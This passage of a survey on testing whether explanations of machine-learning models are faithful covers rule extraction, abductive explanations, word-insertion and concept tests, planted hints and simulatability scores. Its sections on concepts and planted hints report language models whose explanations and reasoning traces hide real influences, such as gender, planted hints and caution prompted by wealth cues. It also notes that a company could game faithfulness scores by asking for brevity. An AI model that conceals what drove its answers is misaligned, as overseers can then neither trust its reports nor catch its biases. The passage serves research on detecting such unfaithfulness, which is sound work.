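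The result is a statistical guarantee that the rule's precision reaches the threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is weak when δ is large. Yu and colleagues report τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.6, which by their own definition requires only a 40% chance that the rule is at least 95% precise.

Their measurements show how narrow these rules can be. When Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, classified film reviews as positive or not, the average anchor had 4.34 conditions and a coverage of 0.10, meaning it applied to a tenth of the altered copies of one review. A rule that requires four particular words will apply to hardly any other real review. Each explanation took 513 seconds on average.

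Yu and colleagues' own method, MAnchors, stores half-finished rules and adapts them to similar inputs. It cut the time to 59 seconds, and its rules had a coverage of 0.09 and a length of 5.39. They call the quality "relatively stable", but the rules became 24% longer, just under the 25% limit they had set when tuning the method.

### Sets, lists and the order of rules

Two common ways to combine rules into a description of a whole model are rule lists and decision sets. In a rule list, the computer checks the rules in order and uses the first one that fits. In a decision set, the rules have no order, and each is meant to make sense on its own.

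The meaning of a rule in an ordered list depends on the rules before it. Suppose a list begins "if the patient is over 60, heart disease" and continues "otherwise, if the pain is non-anginal and exercise brings on no angina, no heart disease". On its own, the second rule applies to 200 patients with a precision of 95%. If 50 of them are over 60 and all ten mismatches are in this group, the rule in second place applies to only 150 patients, with a precision of 100%. If the two rules are swapped, it again applies to 200 patients with a precision of 95%, and a 70-year-old who meets its conditions now gets "no heart disease". A reader of the tenth rule in a list has to keep in mind that the first nine did not apply.

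Lists score perfectly on overlap and coverage because every patient gets exactly one rule, even if it is only the final "otherwise", so these two metrics are no use for comparing a list with a set.

Decision sets have to earn good scores. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, built a method called MUSE that groups rules under descriptions of subpopulations, such as people who smoke and don't exercise. It searches for a set R with a high value of

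score(R) = λ₁·cover − λ₂·disagreement − λ₃·overlap − λ₄·conditions − λ₅·repeated features

Cover is the number of cases that fit at least one rule. Disagreement counts the cases where a rule's prediction differs from the model's. The last term discourages using the same feature both to describe a subgroup and to explain decisions within it. The weights λ set how much each term counts relative to the others. The published formula numbers the weights differently and adds constants to keep every term positive. There are also hard limits, including a maximum of 20 rules in the experiments.

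For example, a rule with three conditions might cover 40 new patients and 10 whom one other rule already covers, and give the wrong answer for four. With all weights at 1, adding it changes the score by 40 − 4 − 20 − 3 = +13. The overlap penalty is 20 because the formula counts each overlapping pair of rules twice. If the weight on disagreement is 5, the change is 40 − 20 − 20 − 3 = −3, so the rule is not worth adding.

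A patient who fits no rule adds nothing to disagreement in this formula, so disagreement isn't simply the opposite of fidelity. An empty set has no disagreement, overlap or conditions, and cover is the only term that gives a set with rules a higher score than an empty one. Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases, but Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that their search reaches at least about a fifth of the best possible score. The added constants are so large that, with weights of similar size, an empty set would reach that threshold too, which weakens the result.

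The experiments are better evidence. For a network that predicts depression, MUSE's rules reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of ten conditions per rule. That is still a lot to read, but the other methods needed at least 20. Its rule sets covered 95% to 98% of cases, with overlap between 1% and 2%.

Tie-breaking can also reintroduce an order among the rules in a decision set. In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) show two rules for a network that predicts whether people will give blood. One predicts "no donation" if a person's past donations total more than 250 and at most 4,250 cubic centimetres. The other predicts "donation" if the total is between 1,250 and 8,500 and the last donation was more than one and at most four months ago. Someone who has given 2,000 cubic centimetres, most recently three months ago, fits both. The method then uses the more accurate rule,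 which amounts to a ranking that isn't written in the rules.

### What the comparisons have found

Fidelity is hard to interpret without the number of rules that produced it. On census data about income, Alkhatib and colleagues found that Anchors agreed with the model on 91% of cases using 378 rules, while their own method, CEGA, reached 88% with seven. Most people would give up three percentage points of fidelity to read seven rules instead of 378. But in these tests a statistical formula, naive Bayes, combined the rules into predictions, so the 88% measures the seven rules and the formula together. A person who reads the rules without the formula may predict the model's output less accurately.

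*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, August 2026) reports the two figures for graph networks, which classify linked items such as scientific papers that cite other papers. It compares a new method, AXSGC, with an earlier one, LogicXGNN, on three citation networks and a small synthetic graph, where both methods had perfect fidelity.

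| Citation network | AXSGC | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% with 77 rules | 78.6% with 318 rules |
| Citeseer | 83.5% with 72 rules | 76.6% with 445 rules |
| PubMed | 99.9% with 31 rules | 69.7% with 153 rules |

On Citeseer, AXSGC's ten rules with the highest coverage applied to 85.5% of papers, compared with 20.4% for LogicXGNN's, so someone with time to read only ten rules would learn much more from AXSGC. The network classified only 61.7% of test papers correctly. Rules that match its predictions 83.5% of the time must therefore reproduce many of its mistakes, which is appropriate because they are meant to explain what the network does.

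These fidelities should be discounted somewhat because a condition in an AXSGC rule checks whether a word is part of an explanation already computed for the network's answer, not just whether the word occurs in the paper or in one linked to it. Applying the rules therefore requires running the network first, and the conditions may carry information about the answer they are supposed to predict. Training the same decision tree on the plain words would show how much of the advantage remains.

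Results also depend on which model the rules describe. Müller and colleagues trained 50 similarly accurate networks for each of 14 datasets and extracted rules from every network. Their method, CFIRE, takes the features that an attribution method marks as important, finds combinations that recur across cases, and sets ranges around their values in the data. On average, CFIRE outperformed Anchors in 13 of the 14 datasets when both could use the same number of rules, although in five of them the difference was within the spread between networks. When Anchors had no limit on its number of rules, it did better than CFIRE in eight datasets, but used up to three times as many rules.

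CEGA did badly in this study. Its rules for one of the blood-donation networks had a precision of 0.18, compared with 0.93 for CFIRE and 0.89 for Anchors. Yet Alkhatib and colleagues reported 93% agreement for CEGA on a blood-donation dataset. The two teams explained different kinds of model and set CEGA up differently, which may explain the gap. CEGA, CFIRE and AXSGC each look best in the paper that introduced them.

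Vilone and Longo compared only other researchers' methods and found no overall winner. One method, C4.5Rule-PANE, had the best fidelity but by far the largest rule sets. Two others, RxREN and RxNCM, produced the smallest sets, but their rules overlapped heavily. A fourth, REFNE, allows at most three conditions per rule and found no acceptable rule for a chess dataset. A Friedman test, which checks whether some method ranks consistently higher, found no significant difference across the eight metrics for 14 of the 15 datasets. This is unsurprising, since improving on some of the metrics tends to worsen others. Vilone and Longo also report a test statistic of −1414 for all the datasets pooled, but a Friedman statistic cannot be negative, so this result is best ignored.

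*Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) also compared attribution with rules, using a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The model was a weighted sum of words, which gave an advantage to surrogates of the same form. A surrogate that adds up word weights had a fidelity of 0.99 to 1.00, while a decision tree with 20 rules had 0.76 to 0.88. Random rules scored about 0.5, as expected with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Cesarini and colleagues concluded that feature-based explanations have higher fidelity, but their result is weak evidence about models that depend on combinations of words, where rules should have the advantage.

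### Matching the outputs for different reasons

Even a fidelity of 100% would not show that the rules and the model use the same features. The blood-donation data are an extreme example because they record both the number of donations and the total amount of blood, which is always 250 cubic centimetres times the number. CFIRE's condition "more than 1,250 and at most 8,500 cubic centimetres" therefore picks out exactly the people with 6 to 34 donations. Replacing one condition with the other would not change precision, coverage, overlap, length or fidelity on these data. We therefore can't use any metric in this section that relies on the recorded cases to determine whether the network uses the amount, the number or both.

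Most correlated features don't match perfectly, so evaluators can test an explanation on the cases where they differ. In the earlier example, the model relies on age but the explanation cites blood pressure. Suppose the model predicts heart disease for everyone over 60, and the rule predicts it for everyone with high blood pressure. Among 1,000 patients, 970 are either over 60 with high blood pressure or younger with normal blood pressure. The rule agrees with the model on all of these patients and on none of the other 30, so its overall fidelity is 97%.

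An evaluator should look at those 30 patients. More generally, the evaluator can search the data for cases that break the usual correlation between the rule's feature and its likely proxies, and report fidelity on them separately. If there are too few, the evaluator can create some by changing one feature and leaving the other alone. This is the only option for the blood donors, and it means giving the network an input with 20 donations and 1,000 cubic centimetres of blood. The output would show what the network computes, but only for a donor who could not exist in this dataset.

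The difference can matter even if the model doesn't change. If the hospital starts treating high blood pressure more aggressively, many patients over 60 will have normal readings. The model will still predict "heart disease" for them, so a rule that had 97% fidelity will match the model less often.

Anchors is partly protected from mistaking a correlated feature for the one the model uses, because it tests rules on altered records. If the model relies on age but a candidate rule cites high blood pressure, Anchors will hold blood pressure fixed while age varies. The model's answer will then vary too, and the rule's precision will drop. The altered records can be unrealistic, which makes people distrust such tests, but they allow the test to separate correlated features. Measuring fidelity on unaltered hospital records keeps the cases realistic but is worse at separating those features.

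The large comparisons were not designed to catch this problem. Vilone and Longo removed one of each pair of strongly correlated features before training their networks, so few of the remaining features could stand in for one another. Müller and colleagues do consider that equally accurate models can give the same prediction for different reasons. They count a method as robust if its fidelity varies little across the 50 networks for a task. But if those networks give nearly the same outputs, rules that track only outputs will score about equally well on all of them. Their other check comes closer to catching the problem because it measures whether the rules use the features that the attribution method marked as important, but it is only as reliable as that method.

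### Explanations with a logical guarantee

Abductive explanations approach the problem through logic instead of counting. For a model f and an input x, a set of features H is an abductive explanation if

f(x′) = f(x) for every possible x′ that has the same values as x on H

and no smaller set within H has this property. The first part is a rule with a precision of exactly 100%, over all possible inputs and not just a sample. By the criterion of Nguyen and colleagues, it is sufficient in any population.

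The second part rules out features that the model ignores, such as the proxy in the 97% example. If the model never used blood pressure, removing it from H would not affect the guarantee, so an H that included it would not be minimal.

A small model shows how to find one. It gives 5 points for non-anginal pain, 3 for no exercise-induced angina and 1 for normal blood pressure, subtracts 2 for a flat ST segment, and answers "no heart disease" if the total is above zero. Each finding can be present or absent. The man has all four, for a total of 7. The algorithm starts with all four findings fixed and tries to release them one at a time, assuming the worst about those it has released:

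- Releasing the pain finding leaves at least 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, so the answer is safe and the finding can go.
- Releasing exercise as well leaves 1 − 2 = −1, so exercise has to stay.
- Releasing blood pressure leaves 3 − 2 = 1, so it can go.
- The ST segment already counts against the answer, so releasing it cannot make things worse.

The explanation is "exercise brings on no angina", which guarantees the answer on its own. But if the algorithm had tried to release exercise first, it would have ended with "the pain is non-anginal", which is just as valid. An abductive explanation is one set of reasons that guarantees the answer, and there may be others. The one found here omits the finding with the largest weight.

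The computation is fast for models that add up weighted inputs, such as this one and the graph networks of Cavalcante and Rocha. For other models, it can require a search through an enormous number of combinations. The explanations can also be too long to read, because they must hold for every combination of the remaining features, including ones that never occur. In Cora, the median explanation had about 32 items, each a word in a particular paper. In PubMed, the median was 292 and the longest had 45,288.

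Cavalcante and Rocha's guarantee is also narrower than the general definition, because it covers removing words from the papers but not adding new ones. It does not apply to the few dozen global rules that they condense from thousands of these explanations. For those rules, they have only the measured fidelity in the table above.

The same loss occurs when someone reasons exactly about a surrogate. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) built a tool that answers logical questions about decision trees, including trees that imitate another model. It can work out, for instance, which values of an unknown feature would lead to a given answer. State and colleagues say that this tells the user about the original model only if the tree's fidelity is high. They also define fidelity at each leaf, the end point of one path through the tree, as the estimated probability that the original model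 gives the same answer as the tree there. This is more useful than a single average because each patient falls at one leaf, and a tree with 88% fidelity overall could have 99% at one leaf and 60% at another.

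## Changing the input to test a written explanation

A researcher can test the written explanation of the heart patient's result by changing his record, running the model again, and comparing the new answer with the text, even though a computer can't apply that explanation to other patients. If raising his age changes the answer, the explanation should have cited age.

Most tests of this kind change something in the input, check whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentioned what was changed. They look for influences that the explanation leaves out, whereas SCSuff checks whether the stated reasons are enough to determine the answer.

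### Inserting words

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counterfactual test, which inserts words into the input. In one example, a model read a description of a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra and was asked whether "A tall person in a suit" followed from it. The model answered "neutral", meaning the description left this open. When the statement was changed to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction" and explained that a man is not a tall person. The test counts this explanation as unfaithful because it does not mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

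To find such words, they trained a second language model to suggest insertions and tried four suggestions at each of four places in the text. They also tried the same number of random adjectives and adverbs. The tested models were small and had learned to imitate explanations written by people. Depending on the model and dataset, 31% to 59% of test cases had at least one insertion that changed the answer without appearing in the explanation.

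These percentages depend on how hard the researchers searched. They made up to 32 attempts per case and counted the case if any attempt succeeded. Atanasova and colleagues note that more attempts could raise the percentages, and warn against reading them as overall rates of unfaithfulness. A low percentage might only mean that the search was poor.

An inserted word may also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence. An explanation that cites that part would then be at least partly right. Atanasova and colleagues expected this to be rare but did not check.

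They also tried building a new input from the explanation. In one task, the model had to pick which of two sentences violated common sense. The researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation and expected the model to make the same choice, but in up to 40% of cases it did not. For the task with the man in the suit, they relied on explanations that followed set patterns, such as "X is the same as Y", and could build a new input in at most 45% of cases.

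### Explanations that mention everything

A model can pass the counterfactual test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. The explanation then includes every inserted word, but the reader learns nothing about which words mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) prove in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that even a model that answers at random can get a perfect score this way.

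The repair is to look at insertions that did not change the answer as well. A faithful explanation should mention influential words more often than words that made no difference. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 insertions, with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Answer stays the same | 180 | 720 | 900 |

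The counterfactual test uses only the first row and finds 40% of the explanations unfaithful. The phi-CCT, short for phi-correlational counterfactual test, uses the whole table:

φ = (60 × 720 − 40 × 180) / √(100 × 900 × 240 × 760) ≈ 0.28

The numbers under the root are the row and column totals. φ is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so it would be 1 if explanations mentioned all the influential words and no others. If a model mentions 60% of inserted words whether or not they matter, the counterfactual test still gives 40%, but φ drops to 0. φ is undefined for a model that always repeats the whole input, because its mentions never vary. An evaluator should treat that result as a failure.

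The phi-CCT simplifies an earlier test, the CCT, which Siegel and others published in 2024. Instead of recording only whether the answer changed, the CCT measures how far the model's probabilities moved:

impact = ½ Σ | p(y | x′) − p(y | x) |

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and the sum runs over the possible answers y. The CCT is the correlation between this impact and whether the explanation mentions the added word. In one case, a language model with 72 billion parameters had to judge whether an older man sweeping the ground was outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. After someone else's destination changed from "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave a probability of 93.8% to the man being outdoors. The impact was 0.94, and the explanation didn't mention "greyish".

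Probabilities matter most in borderline cases. A shift from 49% to 51% can change the top answer, while a bigger shift from 1% to 49% may not. But such cases were uncommon. Across all the models and settings, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT scores, compared with 9% for the original counterfactual test. The phi-CCT is therefore a useful substitute for the CCT when companies do not reveal their models' probabilities.

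### Long and short explanations

A problem with both correlational tests is that the score depends on how many of the inserted words happen to matter. The concise explanations below come from the worked example. The detailed ones mention more of the inserted words, whether or not those words matter.

| | Concise | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 60% | 90% |
| Other words mentioned | 20% | 50% |
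| Unfaithful by the counterfactual test | 40% | 10% |
| φ if 10% of insertions change the answer | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| φ if 50% of insertions change the answer | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The counterfactual test ranks the detailed explanations above the concise ones. φ ranks the concise ones higher when influential insertions are rare and the detailed ones higher when such insertions are common, even though the model mentions words at the same rates in both cases.

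Insertions rarely change a model's answer. On a dataset of common-sense judgements, only 1.4% changed the answer of the 72-billion-parameter model. Because of this, needless mentions lower the score more than omissions do. Asking for concise explanations improved CCT and phi-CCT scores, so a company could raise its model's scores by telling it to be brief.

Siegel and colleagues propose a metric, F-AUROC, to avoid this. The evaluator asks for explanations of several lengths and plots each length as a point, with the mention rate for uninfluential words on the horizontal axis and the rate for influential words on the vertical axis. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points, and it ranges from 0.5 for explanations that carry no information to 1 for perfect ones. The concise and detailed explanations above would together score 0.76. The mix of influential and uninfluential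 insertions no longer affects the score, because each rate is a percentage within its own group.

They applied these metrics to 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions in each of three datasets. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, keeping only the 5% that sounded most natural. Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores, and all the metrics rose with task accuracy. Training models to follow instructions let users control the length of explanations, but it did not clearly help the models mention more influential words without also mentioning more irrelevant ones.

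This is good evidence that explanations improve with scale on this type of task. But the tasks were common-sense questions and judgements about pairs of sentences, where the sensible reason for an answer is usually also the model's reason. A capable model that has learned to write what people find plausible will therefore often give faithful explanations by coincidence. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility and want tests in which a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

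Matching words is also crude because it misses synonyms and counts a mention even if the text calls the word irrelevant. The written explanation for the heart patient mentions his flat ST segment only to play it down, but a word match would count that as citing the finding. These tests are also unreliable when reasons are redundant. If the record already contains enough to settle the answer, adding another equally good reason changes little, so an explanation that cites the added reason looks unfaithful.

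### From words to concepts

A doctor is more likely to ask whether age or a test result mattered than whether an adjective did. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations by changing factors like these. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

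The full method works as follows:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and writes altered versions that each change or remove one concept.
2. The model under test answers the original and every altered version 50 times, with explanations.
3. A concept's effect is how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes.
4. The helper model reads the explanations and records how often they imply that the concept mattered.
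5. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these mention rates.

The effect in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged over the altered versions x′:

effect = average over x′ of Σ p(y | x′) log [ p(y | x′) / p(y | x) ]

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o's results were:

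| Concept | Effect | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation across these three rows is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 instead because their statistical model pools information across questions to stabilize estimates based on only a few concepts.

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and said that the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the situation was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently made the model cautious, but this was missing from its explanations. Matton and colleagues describe this as hiding the influence of safety measures, which earlier work on these questions had not reported.

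The study tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. Brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The weakest model has the highest score in both columns, which seems to contradict the finding that faithfulness improves with scale. But the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance. The social questions were also designed to give models a plausible reason for a biased answer, so the plausible reason differs from the real one more often than in the tasks Siegel and colleagues used.

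Every model scored lower on the medical questions, even though they had no such trap. One question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.07 and 0.10.

Testing concepts also has an advantage over the word-insertion test. Atanasova and colleagues check the explanation the model gives for the altered input, which may differ from the one the user originally read, whereas Matton and colleagues also include explanations of the original question. But Matton and colleagues' method relies on a helper model that sometimes makes mistakes, and it can fail when concepts are correlated. For example, if a record gives both a patient's age and the year he retired,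 removing his age may have little effect because the model can estimate it from the retirement year.

### Scoring the factors a model names

To avoid interpreting text, Pawar and colleagues had the model name three factors from a fixed list. They compared these factors' necessity and sufficiency scores with the model's ranking of them, and with the scores of the factors it had not named.

| | Choosing an advisor | Rating a risky prompt |
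|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor beats the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beats the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The omission rates for advisors make the models' explanations look worse than they are. Each client profile has 18 fields, and the test compares the highest-scoring of the 15 unnamed fields with the lowest-scoring of the three named ones. A model that named three fields at random would fail this test 815 times out of 816 if no scores were tied. Ties are common when each score rests on three runs, so random choices would fail less often than that, but the models' choices are still clearly informative. The three named fields had an average necessity of 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 of the three best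 unnamed fields, even though the researchers had picked those three for their high scores.

The factors that models name are more reliable in aggregate than individually. In the advisor task, fields that models cited more often also tended to have higher average necessity (correlation 0.90). The correlation was 0.69 for risky prompts. Models most often cited attempts to bypass a chatbot's rules there, but outright harmful requests had more influence on the rating. Someone who used the citations to decide which risks to monitor would get the priorities slightly wrong.

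When GPT-5.4 chose advisors, the share of cases in which it omitted a factor with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The order of the named factors improved less steadily. Its correlation with necessity rose from 0.19 without reasoning to 0.45 at the medium setting, then fell to 0.35 at the highest.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, estimate influence from many decisions instead of altering one input at a time. Their models chose between two options, such as two drugs, that each had a low, medium or high level of four attributes. The models also named the attribute that mattered most. For each model and topic, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 choices:

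log [ P(A) / P(B) ] = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here d_f is how many levels option A is ahead on attribute f, and β_f is that attribute's regression weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety a weight of 0.5. If drug A is one level more effective and two levels safer, efficacy contributes 1.2 and safety 1.0, so efficacy counts as the main driver.

The regressions predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the main driver only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches come from how the driver is defined. It is the attribute that best supports the choice the regression predicts, so when that prediction is wrong, the driver supports the option the model rejected. A model that names a point in favour of its own choice then cannot match it. If models always name such a point, the match rate is about 76% in the cases where the regression predicted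 the choice correctly. Errors in the regression may also explain some of the remaining mismatches.

### Planted hints

A researcher can also plant an influence instead of searching for one. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and justified their answers with arguments about the content, without mentioning the pattern. Turpin and colleagues also created the version of the social bias questions that Matton and colleagues later used.

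A typical hint test asks each question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a different answer. The evaluator keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and counts how many explanations admit to using the hint:

disclosure rate = switches where the explanation mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied this idea to reasoning traces, using six types of hint. When the model had used a hint, the share of traces that disclosed it was often below 20%. This is strong evidence against treating a reasoning trace as a full record of what influenced an answer, because the researchers knew what the influence was, whereas with natural inputs they would have to estimate it.

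The test becomes unreliable when hints rarely change a model's answers. Suppose an older model switches its answer on 300 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 75 of those cases. Its disclosure rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 30%. If a newer model switches on only 12 questions and mentions the hint in three, the rate is also 25%, but the interval runs from about 5% to 57%. Those 12 questions are probably also unusual, for instance because the model could only guess at the answers. Some of the switches may also be random variation unrelated to the hint.

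A model that resists hints can still give unfaithful explanations. For example, it could ignore every suggested answer but conceal the influence of a patient's age. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety testing, Anthropic wrote that it lacked viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness.

One response is to look for influences that nobody planted. Siegel and colleagues describe recent work that compared pairs of inputs for hiring, loan and university admission decisions and found that eight leading language models had biases their explanations did not disclose. These included familiar biases, such as gender, race and religion, and new ones, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing. Another option is to use ordinary inputs and score how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers, as normalized simulatability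 gain does.

Natural influences can also weaken. On the bake-sale question, each of the three concepts had an effect of only 0.03 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept answering "undetermined" whatever the researchers changed. Its faithfulness score was still 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00. When no concept has a noticeable effect, the mention rates have almost nothing to correlate with, so the score must come mainly from tiny differences or from pooling across questions. Evaluators who report a faithfulness score should also report how much the answers changed, whether the influence was planted or natural.

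### When the explanation is itself a changed input

A model can also explain its answer by describing what would have changed it. For example, a model that rates a 60-year-old man as at high risk of heart disease might explain that it would have answered "low risk" if his blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, is much easier to check than a general reason because a researcher can enter 110 and see whether the answer changes to "low risk".

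Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, ran this check on several open models. In their example, a model rejected a CV for a software job and was then asked for a small edit that would reverse its decision. It replaced a biology degree with one in computer science, and in a new session it accepted the edited CV. They call this a self-consistency check. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that such tests measure only self-consistency.

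The new session is essential because a model that still has its first answer and the request for an edit in its context may give the requested answer for that reason alone. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports that keeping this material in the context significantly affected the models' answers to their own counterfactuals.

The results varied by task and type of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model produced reliable counterfactuals for film reviews but not for the other tasks. When asked instead to list the words it couldn't answer without, it did well on two of the other tasks but not on film reviews. Madsen and colleagues kept only questions that the models had answered correctly, so the results do not cover explanations of mistakes, which people often need most. A model asked to black out the important words could also pass the test by blacking out the entire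 text, though the researchers did not see this happen.

Other researchers have since adapted the check. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), the model answers a question from an explanation alone, edits the explanation to support a different answer, then answers again. This tests what the explanation implies, but not which parts of the original input led to the answer.

Passing the check is not enough to make a counterfactual informative. If 110 is the highest blood pressure at which the man's answer changes, a model that says "80" passes, but it greatly exaggerates how much his blood pressure would have to fall. A model that says "120" fails. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne and colleagues measured both problems. They used simple tables with two to four features and got the model's answer for every possible combination, about 1,600 to 1,900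 in each table. They could therefore find the nearest record that changed the answer and calculate

excess distance = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the nearest record that changes the answer

where 1 is the distance between opposite corners of the table.

When the seven models were free to make any change, their counterfactuals usually worked but changed the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, with an average excess distance of 0.50 on the heart-disease table, or half the maximum possible distance. For house prices, it often chose the largest house available. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the edits were often too small to work. On the income table, the average success rate across models fell from 97% to 36%. Even with this instruction, models found a nearest record only 15% of the time on average.

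Mayne and colleagues found that random variation was not the main cause of the failures, since 91% of one model's failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Poor arithmetic was not the main cause either, at least for o3, which identified the closest of four records in every trial. In 30 reasoning traces from another model, the researchers saw no attempt to predict its own answers. The model wrote about the decision boundary as if the boundary belonged to some other system. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

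*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* looks more favourable because it found that the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But its smallest models had around one billion parameters, whereas the smallest that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion. Much of the improvement may come from models becoming large enough to do the task at all. The tasks were also easier to pass without self-knowledge. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review will change almost any model's answer, so a model can succeed by knowing how reviews work. The edits stayed close to the original text, but nobody can search every possible review to check whether a smaller edit would have been enough.

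The same study gives a reason not to judge these explanations by how sensible they look. In one condition, the models first identified the main reasons for their answers and then edited those parts of the text. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the models' answers less often.

A doctor who gets a counterfactual can at least check whether the stated change works by entering the altered record in a new session, which takes one extra query. Checking whether a smaller change would have worked takes more queries, and with many features there may be too many combinations to try.

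## Predicting the model from its explanation

A doctor who reads why the model cleared one patient will form expectations about what it will do with the next. Simulatability is how well such expectations match the model's behavior. Researchers often measure it by using a second language model instead of a human reader. The second model gets an input and an explanation and predicts the tested model's output, and a computer checks the prediction. This avoids the obstacle to deletion tests on text, because nobody has to decide which part of the record a sentence in the explanation refers to.

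The observer can read any form of explanation. For the man with chest pain, it could get the five scores of the attribution map, the two-condition rule, the written reason, or the transcript of the doctor's three questions, each followed by the same altered record. All four explanations could then be scored on the same scale. *ALMANACS* (2023), a fully automated benchmark, applied a test of this kind to counterfactuals, written rationales and two kinds of attribution map. On average across its topics, none of the four helped an observer predict two small language models better than it could with no explanation. Either the explanations contained little of value or the observer couldn't use them. A common scale may still be unfair, because a language model may get more out of a paragraph than out of a list of numbers.

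### When the explanation gives away the answer

In the simplest test, the observer predicts the model's answer for the same input that the explanation is about. The explanation can reveal that answer, which is called label leakage. If the written reason for the heart patient ended with "so heart disease is unlikely", the observer could predict the answer without learning why the model gave it. Good explanations also leak answers. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that explanations written by people leak the answer for about 85% of a set of common-sense questions and 97% of a set of sentence pairs.

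They used T5-Base, a small language model, as the observer and had it predict each answer three times: from the input and the explanation, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone was enough, they counted it as leaking. They then calculated how much the explanations improved prediction in each group and gave the two groups equal weight:

gain = accuracy from input and explanation − accuracy from input alone

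LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and improve the observer's accuracy by 2 points, while the other 20 do not leak and improve it by 10. The plain average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points, but LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is (2 + 10)/2 = 6 points.

The adjustment can change how well a model appears to explain its answers. On the sentence pairs, the observer predicted 99.97% of one trained model's answers using its explanations, and 98.36% of people's answers using theirs, but the LAS was almost the same, at 4.34 and 4.31 respectively. Another model's explanations gave an accuracy of 93.72% but an LAS of −15.83, because those that didn't leak tended to mislead the observer.

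Equal weighting makes the score noisy when one group is small. In the example, one more correct prediction among the 20 non-leaking cases raises LAS by 2.5 points, while one more among the 80 leaking cases raises it by 0.6. The 95% interval around the 4.34 is ±4.12 points. LAS also doesn't estimate how much a reader would gain from these explanations, which is 3.6 points in the example.

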